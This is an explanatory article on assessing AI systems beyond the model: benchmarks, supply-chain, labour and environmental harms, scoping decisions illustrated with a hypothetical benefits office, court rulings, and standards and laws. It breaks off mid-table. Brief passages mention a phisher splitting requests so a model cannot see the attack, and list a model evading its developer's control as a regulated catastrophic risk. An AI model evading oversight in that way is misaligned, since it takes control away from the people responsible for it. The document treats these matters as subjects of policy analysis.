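# Assessing an AI system together with its supply chain, its infrastructure and the harms it causes to others

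## From testing a model to assessing a whole system

Whole-system assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of an AI product together with the organisations that run it, the workers and suppliers behind it, the data centres, electricity and water it uses, and the people it harms who never use it. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. The UK House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) broadly describes this field as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI, though researchers disagree about which risks count. Most evaluation in the field covers only the model, which is the trained component that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer.

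### What a model evaluation measures

The usual test is a benchmark, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, define as a dataset of prompts or tasks together with a metric for scoring the model's performance. A tester picks a risk, such as wrong advice about welfare payments, writes 500 questions with known answers, runs the model on them and calculates the share it gets right. The tester then compares that share with a threshold, say 95%. The threshold is a judgement about what is good enough, and no measurement supplies it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that every evaluation rests on such judgements, starting with the choice of what to test.

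Benchmarks are easy to repeat and let a buyer compare two models on equal terms. A model that fails a well-made benchmark is a poor purchase, but a pass is harder to interpret. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which give a harmless error the same weight as a disastrous one. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. About 81% tested only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and only 34% explicitly specified which risks they covered.

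The score also depends on how the tester reaches the model. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 prompts from two benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website, which ordinary users see, and through the programming interface, which most testers use. They ran each prompt three times per route, with web search on and with it off. In the worst condition, 21% of prompts got inconsistent answers across the three runs. Turning on web search cut accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. The two routes differed in accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, but the model often refused a prompt in one setting and answered it in another. The study covered one company's model over one week, so the exact figures will not carry over to other products. Still, an organisation whose staff use a chat window has reason to doubt a score obtained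 through the programming interface.

Many evaluations involve people, but usually as judges. Google, for example, asked domain experts to judge whether two versions of its Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) compares experts in this role to measuring instruments. Their ratings describe the model's answers but don't show what a person would do with them.

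### A benefits office and the terms for assessing it

In a hypothetical case, a public benefits office buys a chat assistant built on a commercial language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The office's 2,000 caseworkers use the assistant to look up rules and draft letters to claimants. Each caseworker sends it 40 queries a day on 250 days a year, for a total of 20 million queries a year.

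Even if every query had a right answer and the assistant gave it 99% of the time, the office would still receive 200,000 wrong answers a year. How many claimants lose money as a result depends on whether caseworkers check the drafts, how much time their managers allow for checking, and how easily a claimant can appeal. No test of the model measures these things. The 99% figure also leaves out the pay of the people who labelled the model's training data and the water supply of the town beside the data centre.

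The following terms separate these matters.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained component that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any use | The language model before anyone connects it to the office's files |
| AI system | A model with its software, its users and operators, and the rules under which they work | The assistant, the caseworkers, the technical staff, and the rule that a caseworker approves every letter |
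| Sociotechnical | Made of people, organisations and technology whose joint behaviour cannot be read off any one part | Drafting gets faster, managers raise the daily target, and caseworkers check less |
| Harm | An outcome that damages people or their interests | A family loses a month of housing support |
| Hazard | A state of the system that, together with unfavourable conditions, leads to harm | Caseworkers approve drafts unread; a family loses money once a draft misstates a rule |
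| Externalised harm | Harm that falls on people or places outside the deal between the system's seller and its buyer | A town near the data centre runs short of drinking water |
| Impact assessment | A structured study of the likely effects of a system or project, usually made before approval | Before signing, the office studies which claimants a wrong answer would hurt most |
| Assurance | The work of giving others justified confidence in a claim about a system | An outside auditor checks the claim that caseworkers read every letter |

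Writers use these terms differently, and "AI system" varies most. Weidinger and colleagues use it to mean a model with its fine-tuning and filters, ready to go into a product. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, use it to mean a model placed in an application. The definition in the table is broader than both because it includes the people and the rules. A supplier's promise of a "safe AI system" in the narrow sense therefore doesn't cover how caseworkers will use it.

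Externalised harm from generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, is well documented. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people or organisations that had not chosen to interact with the system. For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages because machine-written stories had overwhelmed the editors.

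That majority is a weak guide to how often such harm happens. Incident databases over-represent sensational events and miss harm that builds up slowly. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found instead that most of the harm fell on the person using the system. Malicious use was the largest single cause in the newer set, with 198 incidents. Many of these were deepfakes and fraud, and an office assistant is an unlikely tool for either. Still, the incidents show that testing only for harm to users would miss a good deal of real damage.

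### Where the approach comes from

*Navigating AI Safety* (Misra and Mitra, 2024) traces the word "sociotechnical" to studies of labour in British coal mines. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London described what happened when mines mechanised. Small crews had once done the whole job of getting coal, but the new method divided it among large shifts that each did one part. Output was disappointing, and absence and stress rose. The machinery worked, but it fitted poorly with the way the work was organised, which is why later writers treat the social and the technical as two subsystems of one larger system.

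Environmental law contributed the practice of studying a project's effects before approving it. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major projects, and of the alternatives, before going ahead. Agencies therefore had to document harm to outsiders, although the Act did not oblige them to choose the least harmful option.

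Safety engineers have changed their account of how accidents happen. An older approach, developed in industries that handled dangerous materials in tightly controlled processes, examined how each component could fail and added up the results to judge the safety of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that this approach fails where software and people interact with great freedom, because harm can then arise from the interaction between parts. AI evaluators have been slow to apply these lessons. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes the field's methods as not yet mature and recommends practices that other safety fields already follow, such as monitoring incidents after release.

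Algorithmic impact assessment applied the model of environmental impact assessment to software. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed that public agencies, such as those that run benefits offices, assess automated decision systems before adopting them, tell the public about them, invite comment and give outside researchers a way to examine them.

### Three layers of evaluation

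Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, combined several of these lines of work in a framework of three layers, which differ in what the evaluator examines. They use misinformation as their example.

At the capability layer, evaluators examine the model and its technical parts, including training data and filters. They can measure how often the model produces false statements, for example. At the human interaction layer, they study who uses the product, for what purpose, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether people believe its false statements. At the systemic impact layer, they study the institutions, economy and natural environment around the product. Widespread false output might damage trust in shared media, and the damage would depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

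In the benefits office, a capability test measures how often the assistant misstates a rule, and an interaction study measures how often caseworkers notice. A systemic study might examine whether appeals rise across the whole benefits service, or whether claimants stop trusting official letters. The layers overlap, and evaluators can work on all of them at once.

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) assigns the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to do the work: model developers for capability, application developers and public authorities for human interaction, and broader public stakeholders for systemic impact. The last assignment is the weakest, because a seller and a benefits office have little reason under their contract to pay for research on a distant town.

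This scheme has no separate layer for the supply chain. It puts energy use under capability, harm to data annotators under human interaction, and data centres' use of local water under systemic impact. An assessor could cover all of these without learning which company supplied what, so a whole-system assessment needs a separate step for tracing suppliers.

Alongside the framework, the Google DeepMind group gathered the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6% addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The figures are now dated, and the collection was never exhaustive. They also count published evaluations, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone ran them.

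Later surveys divide the field differently, so none of them directly updates the 2023 split. The most similar is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten research conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% drew on audits. The definitions partly explain this imbalance. The classification was based on titles and abstracts, and it reserved "safety" for highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. Most work on discrimination and privacy went into a separate ethics class, where 10.5% of papers studied people and 4.8% drew on deployed systems.

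Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 later sources, most of them independent, on how they evaluated topics including bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour. Scores ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations averaged 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the labour of data workers and content moderators, and independent evaluators could rarely fill that gap without the developers' records. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, so a detailed report of a bad study would still score well. The survey also left out effects on society at large, the least developed part of the field in 2023.

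None of these counts include work that companies keep to themselves. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, and those from industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Five people recruited largely through professional networks cannot represent an industry, but their accounts suggest that companies know more about how people use their products than has been published. A benefits office could ask its supplier for that evidence before signing a contract.

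### The safety paradox

In February 2026 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports research on engineering safety, published *The AI Safety Paradox*, a literature review by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026). *The AI Safety Paradox* makes a broad case for looking beyond the product and its users, and is groundwork for a larger study of AI in engineered systems such as transport and power networks. The reviewers analysed 333 sources on critical infrastructure, worker safety and environmental safety, with a focus on India, the European Union, China, the United States, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They limited the search to 20 days and included news reports, think-tank papers and newsletters as well as academic research.

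The review's thesis is that measurable safety improvements from AI often come with new harms. The improvements tend to be quick and easy to count, while the harms may be slow, scattered and hard to trace, and may fall on other people. Robots spare factory workers from injury and strain, but studies in China link them to more depression and anxiety among workers. Driverless cars may make travel cheaper and more efficient, which may lead people to travel more. One study in the review estimates that, because of this extra travel, autonomous electric cars might emit 8% more greenhouse gases over their whole life than ordinary electric cars. At the benefits office, managers might see letter errors fall on a chart while the system strains a water supply in a place they have never visited.

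"Paradox" is a strong word for this, since a gain in one place doesn't contradict a loss in another. The review also collects cases without sampling them, so it cannot establish how often gains and harms occur together, and the findings on robots and mental health are correlations. Some of its evidence counts against treating the pairing as inevitable. In Germany, new jobs and retraining seem to have softened the effect of robots on some workers' mental health. Still, an assessor who measures only the gain will not know whether there is also a loss.

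Coldicutt, in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, draws the conclusion that safety is an emergent characteristic, one that arises from the whole arrangement, and that it requires a safe supply chain, safe deployment and safe operation over time. On that view the benefits office cannot buy safety along with the model. It has to assess its own arrangement, and to look again when the supplier changes the model or managers change the targets. The work runs in roughly this order:

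1. Decide what the assessment covers, and find out which standards and laws apply.
2. Trace the suppliers, resources and payments behind the assistant, and record what suppliers do not disclose.
3. Look for hazards in the way caseworkers, managers, suppliers and software interact.
4. Measure energy, carbon, water and materials.
5. Study the effects on people near data centres and power plants, on data workers, moderators and miners, and on claimants and public services.
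6. Weigh gains and harms that fall on different people.
7. Write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for this use in this office.

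## Deciding what the assessment covers

The system boundary separates what an assessment examines from what it leaves out. The benefits office has to set this boundary before collecting evidence, because it determines whom the assessors interview, which records they request and what the work costs. Assessing only the model would give the office little more than a benchmark score, but the office would never finish if it tried to assess everything connected with the assistant, including cobalt mines, the electricity grid and public trust in government.

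"Upstream" means what goes into making and running the system, such as chips, electricity and data labelling. "Downstream" means what follows from its use, such as a wrong payment. Some safety engineers use the words differently. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the study of a system in the setting where it is used "downstream" safety, and the study of a general model's dangerous abilities "upstream" safety. Neither sense refers to suppliers.

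### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

The best-known case for looking beyond the model is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024. In their main example, a phishing attacker asks a model for an email urging a named employee to open an attachment before a deadline. Managers and marketing staff send similar emails every day. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker need not show it to the model. The model could therefore refuse all such requests only by refusing to write ordinary email. Disinformation works similarly, since a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question without specifying a setting, and that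 defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

The essay is mostly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. It accepts that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children in any setting. It also says that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Wrong advice on welfare rules is very similar, so the benefits office can learn a good deal from testing the model.

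The argument is also weaker for AI that carries out a whole attack. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of systems that can research a victim, write the email, take over the account and hide the traces. A system doing all of that has much of the context that a model writing one email lacks. An attacker could still divide the work among several accounts so that no single session reveals the plan.

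Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss model testing and Cullen does not call it sufficient. Cullen mainly discusses where to intervene, which is separate from where to judge the result. Retraining the model might be the cheapest way to reduce misstated rules, but the office would still have to examine how caseworkers check drafts before it could call the letters safe.

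An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses Hurricane Katrina to show how an inquiry that stops at one component can miss other causes. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the disaster, in which nearly 1,400 people died.

### Harms along the supply chain

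Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason to assess the setting in which a system is used, but not its suppliers. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue that assurance concentrates on harm to individuals after release, so a system can be labelled "ethical" while exploitative labour and polluting extraction in its supply chain go unexamined. Their table, shortened here, classifies harms by the stage at which they arise and the scale at which people suffer them. "Collective" refers to a smaller group, such as a workforce or a local community, and "societal" to a whole society.

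| Scale | Resource extraction | Resource processing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Exploitative labour; data theft | Exploitative labour; use of personal data without consent | Manipulation; physical harm; unfair surveillance |
| Collective | Exploitation of indigenous or marginalised groups; exploitation of community resources | Exploitation of indigenous or marginalised groups; loss of group privacy | Discrimination against groups; exploitation of gig workers |
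| Societal | Depleted natural resources; loss of biodiversity | Emissions from training; chemical waste; water use | Emissions from use; wider inequality; less trust in institutions |

An assessor can go through the table's nine cells and ask what belongs in each for the system being assessed. Thomas and colleagues offer the table as a simple aid with overlapping categories. It lists water use only under processing, although data centres also use water to run models after release, and only as a societal harm, although a shortage may affect a single town. The table doesn't show how likely or how large a harm is.

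Thomas and colleagues argue that AI assurance should not ignore supply-chain harms just because producing laptops and running search engines cause many of the same ones. They see the overlap as a reason to borrow methods from other industries. They add that AI makes some existing harms worse and creates new problems. For example, training produces its own emissions, and general models that many firms adapt have made supply chains much more complex.

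This reply shows that AI assurance cannot ignore suppliers, but not that every buyer of AI should investigate a mine. A benefits office that tried would do it badly, and would do better to ask what its purchase adds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar comparison for misuse. They call it marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from releasing a model compared with the risk from existing models and other technology. Applied to suppliers, the comparison excludes the caseworkers' laptops, which the office would own anyway, and includes the servers that run the assistant.

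### How far the word "safety" should stretch

Some readers may object that a boundary this wide makes "safety" cover everything. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject two narrower conceptions. One reserves the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalizes bias, privacy and environmental damage. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical work on the goals of advanced AI and proposals for licensing it. They judge a definition by whether it explains what established safety research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm.

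They deny that their definition is so broad that it is trivial. Much ethical work on AI falls outside it, such as work on who may legitimately hold power, justice for people a system has already harmed, and how AI could help people flourish. That is a good answer for a field of research, which can pursue many projects at once. But an assessor has one budget, and the definition doesn't help them decide whether to spend next week on claimants' appeals or on chip factories.

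*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) argues for a tighter limit. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm to people and property, and more recently to the environment. The paper would add psychological harm, defined as emotional or mental suffering or distress, but not systemic harms such as the erosion of democratic norms. It argues that systemic harms are indirect, slow and dependent on politics and culture, so engineers' methods for identifying and rating risks do not work on them, and that including them might overload the discipline. It quotes John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, as saying that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

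One of their examples carries over easily to the benefits office. Dora is an automated assistant that holds clinical conversations by telephone with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the simple consultations, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster. The same could happen to caseworkers if the assistant speeds up routine letters and leaves them with a day full of disputes.

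The proposal defines safety by the kind of harm, wherever in the supply chain it occurs, so it covers both an injured miner and a polluted river. It suits the benefits office poorly on financial harm, because Fearnley and colleagues place economic harm under "ethical AI", which they distinguish from "safe AI". If a family lost housing support, only the resulting distress or physical harm would count, which an office that exists to make such payments can hardly accept. Their doubts about systemic harm are more persuasive, since trust in government has many causes and no study of one assistant could isolate its share. The office should list such effects as unmeasured so that readers do not assume it found no harm.

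### Tests for inclusion

Five tests can turn these arguments into decisions.

| Test | Question | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Would the effect be absent or smaller without the assistant? | The servers use electricity for every query |
| Foreseeability | Could a competent assessor expect the effect, even from uses that the rules forbid? | Some caseworkers will approve drafts unread |
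| Size | How many people does the whole effect reach, how badly and for how long? | A month without housing support may cost a family its home |
| Power to change | Can the office alter the effect through design, contract terms, choice of supplier or a refusal to buy? | Managers can lower the daily target |
| Other assessors | Has someone competent already assessed the effect and published the results? | A regulator may publish air readings near a power plant |

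The office should list an effect if the assistant contributes to it and an assessor could foresee it. The effect's size determines how much work it deserves. The office's power and the work of other assessors determine whether the office investigates for itself, asks the supplier or relies on published evidence.

Foreseeable effects include those of predictable rule-breaking. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that carmakers must account for failures arising from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even where a contract prohibits it. By the same reasoning, letters that go unread remain within the assessment even though the rules require a caseworker to approve every letter.

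The size of a harm is easy to misjudge, because each customer's share of a large harm is tiny. Suppose each query used one watt-hour of electricity, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic. The office's 20 million queries would use 20 megawatt-hours a year. A 330-megawatt data centre running constantly at full load would use about 2.9 million megawatt-hours, so the office's share would be less than 0.001%. If every customer did a similar sum and ignored the power plant, none of them would examine it. The office should judge the size of a harm by its whole effect on the people who bear it, and record its own share separately.

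The test of whether an organisation has the power to change something is the one most open to abuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses and leave systemic risks to others, which is sensible for an office with a few analysts. But a buyer that used this test alone could ignore anything its supplier controls. The office cannot move a data centre, but it can ask where the data centre is, require disclosure in the contract or buy from another supplier. Where it has little power, it can do a short inquiry and pass the concern to someone with more power.

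For the last test, the office needs to find the regulator's report and check its date and what it covered, because the existence of a regulator is not enough.

### How courts have drawn the line

Courts face the same question of scope when someone challenges an environmental review. Their rulings apply particular statutes to public authorities and do not determine the scope of an AI assessment, but the reasoning is useful because lawyers on both sides have argued against it.

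A dispute in Imperial County, California, was about splitting a project to avoid environmental review. California requires this review when an agency has discretion to shape or refuse a project, but exempts "ministerial" approvals, in which officials only check fixed criteria. In December 2025 the Imperial County Planning Commission (2025) considered a proposal to exempt a merger of land parcels as a minor change in land-use limits. According to the county's later exemption notice, *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), the merger would combine five parcels and a road into a single site of about 75 acres for a data centre complex with an electrical substation, batteries and backup gas generators.

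The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the approvals. In September 2026 Judge L. Brooks Anderholt ruled that county officials had illegally shielded the complex from state review, as Suzuki (2026) reported in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026), Anderholt wrote that an agency must identify the project before it classifies individual permits, and may not "divide one integrated development into smaller pieces". The ruling requires an environmental impact report on the whole project but does not ban the data centre.

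The developer, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, had made a serious argument that the county lacked the power to change the project. Its lawyer, Sebastian Rucci, pointed out in *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision* (2026) that county zoning already allowed a data centre on the land. The rules for grading, or levelling the ground, set four conditions, all about earthwork, and none let the county demand a smaller or quieter building. Rucci called a review that could not change the outcome an "idle exercise". Anderholt's tentative decision of 31 August had relied on the county engineer's authority to attach conditions, refuse a grading permit or refer it to the county board. It had also cited state guidelines that treat a project with both ministerial and discretionary elements as discretionary. Rucci objected that every permit ordinance in California contains powers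 like the engineer's. He has said he will seek a new trial and, if that fails, appeal. Either way, a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

The parties also disagreed about what the project was. Early plans had 132 gas generators, but the developer said later plans had 20. Sierra Club and City of Imperial (2026) replied that no credible evidence supported the reduction, and blamed the confusion on the lack of an approved site plan.

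Software buyers can split a project just as easily. The benefits office might approve the assistant as a small addition to an existing licence, later connect it to claimants' files, and then let it send routine letters without approval. Each change could pass as minor, so the office might never assess the whole arrangement. The office should write one dated description of everything it plans to do with the assistant, and assess that.

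Plans are often vague at the start, and Minnesota courts have reached different results in two disputes over vague plans. In June 2026 the state Court of Appeals held that the city of Faribault knew too little about a proposed data centre to decide that it needed no fuller review, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Minnesota Court of Appeals Pauses Construction of Hyperscale Data Center*. The developer's side said the review had used some estimates and ranges because the design was preliminary, MPR News (2026) reported. A few weeks earlier, a county judge had sided with the city of Lakeville over a review that named no project, according to another MPR News report (2026). The Faribault ruling is the safer guide for the benefits office, which can begin with estimates but should not use them to justify skipping a fuller study once the supplier has settled the details.

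The highest courts of the United Kingdom and the United States have taken different approaches to indirect effects. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the environmental assessment of an oil project in Surrey had to include emissions from burning the oil, even though it would be burned elsewhere. All sides accepted that someone would inevitably burn it. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, contrasted oil with steel, which goes into many products with different uses.

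In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that the federal rail regulator, when reviewing an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah, did not have to study the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The majority reasoned that these were separate projects over which the regulator had no authority, and told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable decisions about where a review should stop. The two courts applied different statutes, so neither ruling refutes the other.

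The reasoning in *Finch* supports including the electricity that runs the benefits office's assistant, since no query can run without it. The link to the supplier's next data centre is much weaker, because the supplier might build it even without this customer, and *Seven County* would leave the data centre's effects to whoever approves its construction. The comparison with steel also suggests dividing the work so that the benefits office assesses its own use of the model, because it knows what its caseworkers will do with it, while the developer cannot foresee every use of a general model.

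### The boundary for the benefits office

The office begins with its dated description of what it plans to do with the assistant. It then lists the possible harms, works back from each to the people and components that contribute to it, and applies the five tests.

| Matter | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, lost payments and appeals | Investigate fully | The office contributes directly, holds the case records and can change the procedure |
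| Caseworkers' workload and stress | Investigate fully | Managers set the targets, and no one else is studying this office |
| Electricity, water and carbon from running the assistant | Estimate from supplier data | The effect is certain, but the supplier has the meters |
| People living near the data centres | Ask for locations, then use public records | The harm may be large, and the office has little direct power over it |
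| Data workers and content moderators | Ask the supplier and check independent research | The supplier holds the employment and contract records |
| Mining for chips | Rely on existing mineral audits and record the gaps | The office cannot trace a single chip to a mine |
| Catastrophic misuse of the underlying model | Rely on evaluations by the developer and independent specialists | The office lacks the expertise to test for it |
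| Caseworkers' laptops | Leave out | The office would own them anyway |
| The supplier's future data centres | Leave out | Others will decide whether to build them, and the office's contribution is uncertain |
| National trust in government | Leave unmeasured | The office cannot separate the assistant's effect from other causes |

Environmental accounting has its own boundary rules, which may divide the electricity and water figures further.

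For everything it leaves out or hands to others, the office records the reason, the date, who decided and what event would reopen the matter. It might record that it will reconsider future data centres if the supplier plans a building mainly to serve government contracts, and laptops if the assistant requires new ones.

The office has an incentive to keep the list of full investigations short, since it pays for them and may not like the results. It should therefore show the draft boundary to a claimants' organisation and the caseworkers' union before work begins, and publish their objections to anything the final boundary leaves out.

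## What current standards and laws require

After setting the boundary of its assessment, the benefits office must find out which rules bind it and which published methods it can borrow. The answer depends on where the office is, whether it builds the assistant or only uses it, and how much the assistant influences decisions about claimants. The office is hypothetical and has no stated country, so this section can use it to compare several sets of rules.

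### The US risk management framework

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) for voluntary use by any organisation. *AI RMF 1.0* defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. It includes harm to communities, society, the environment and the planet, and notes that the people harmed by a system are not always its users.

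The framework sorts harms into those affecting people, organisations and ecosystems. *Framing AI risks*, a consultancy's summary, lists the global financial system, the supply chain and the natural environment under ecosystems, so the term covers any network of connected parts. The supply chain entry concerns harm to the chain itself, such as a disruption that stops deliveries. This differs from harm to people working within the chain, such as underpaid data labellers, which can occur even when the chain is running well.

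NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which remains current until the revision is finished. The document now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction clearly affects the framework's category on workforce diversity. The item on environmental impact does not mention climate change, so it could stay. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note on a version for operators of critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

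### Methods for impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is a guide to assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. It recommends when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it and what to record: the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, its data and model, the setting, the people affected, and the likely benefits and harms. It also covers environmental impact. It sets no pass mark. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. According to a comparison by NIST, it has separate controls for assessing effects on individuals and groups and for assessing effects on society.

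In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor analyses the context for risk factors, consults the people affected, rates each possible harm and writes a plan to prevent or reduce it. The ratings cover how serious the harm is, how many people it reaches, how probable it is and whether it can be reversed. Rating reversibility separately would help the benefits office, because the same wrong letter may lead to a late payment or to an eviction, which is harder to reverse. HUDERIA is not binding. It covers pollution mainly through the effects on people's rights.

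Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, its data, the decision and the precautions taken. It converts the answers into a percentage and assigns one of four impact levels, each with its own requirements.

Suppose a system scores 58%, which puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the tool cuts the score by 15%, to about 49%. The system then drops to Level II, where software may decide without a person. The points are based on what the department reports about its precautions, so a well-documented precaution that fails in practice can still lower the level.

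The Canadian tool includes a question about the environment, but only about the decision's effects on it. A benefits department could truthfully answer that granting housing support has little environmental effect, without mentioning the data centre.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest of the binding laws compared here. It bans some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists certain uses that control access to essential public services as high-risk. The Act's own list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits.

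The benefits office's assistant is a borderline case. The Act exempts a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. Looking up rules and drafting letters might qualify for the exemption, but recommending which claimants to refuse would not. If the supplier sold the assistant for general office work and the office began using it to judge eligibility, the office could take on the legal duties of a provider. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

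For a high-risk system, a public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It describes:

- the process in which the body will use the system, for how long and how often
- the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

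The body sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. Claimants are covered even though they never use the assistant. The list does not mention suppliers' workers or the places where the servers run.

General-purpose models, such as the one behind the assistant, fall under different rules. Their developers must document the model's known or estimated energy consumption and give that figure to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The information they must give companies that build products on the model need not include it. The benefits office, which needs the figure for its own assessment, has no right to it under either rule.

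Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025 explains how to comply. It requires signatories to analyse four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to society as a whole. Coldicutt and colleagues counted 28 signatories in early 2026.

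Much of this is not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, including benefits, to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The duties of general-purpose model developers have applied since August 2025.

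One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an officially published "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice does not bring the same presumption.

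### Frontier laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

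California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many kinds of harm. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover incorrect letters that made 5,000 families lose their housing support over a year, any number of illnesses caused by a power plant's fumes, or the working conditions of content moderators.

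These omissions are deliberate, because the laws address rare disasters that other laws handle badly. But the omissions mean that a supplier's compliance with SB 53 is no evidence about most of the harms on the office's list.

### The frameworks compared

In the table, "suppliers" covers the people and companies upstream of the system, and "non-users" covers anyone affected who doesn't operate it.

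| Framework | What it assesses | Suppliers | Non-users | Environment | Evidence | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
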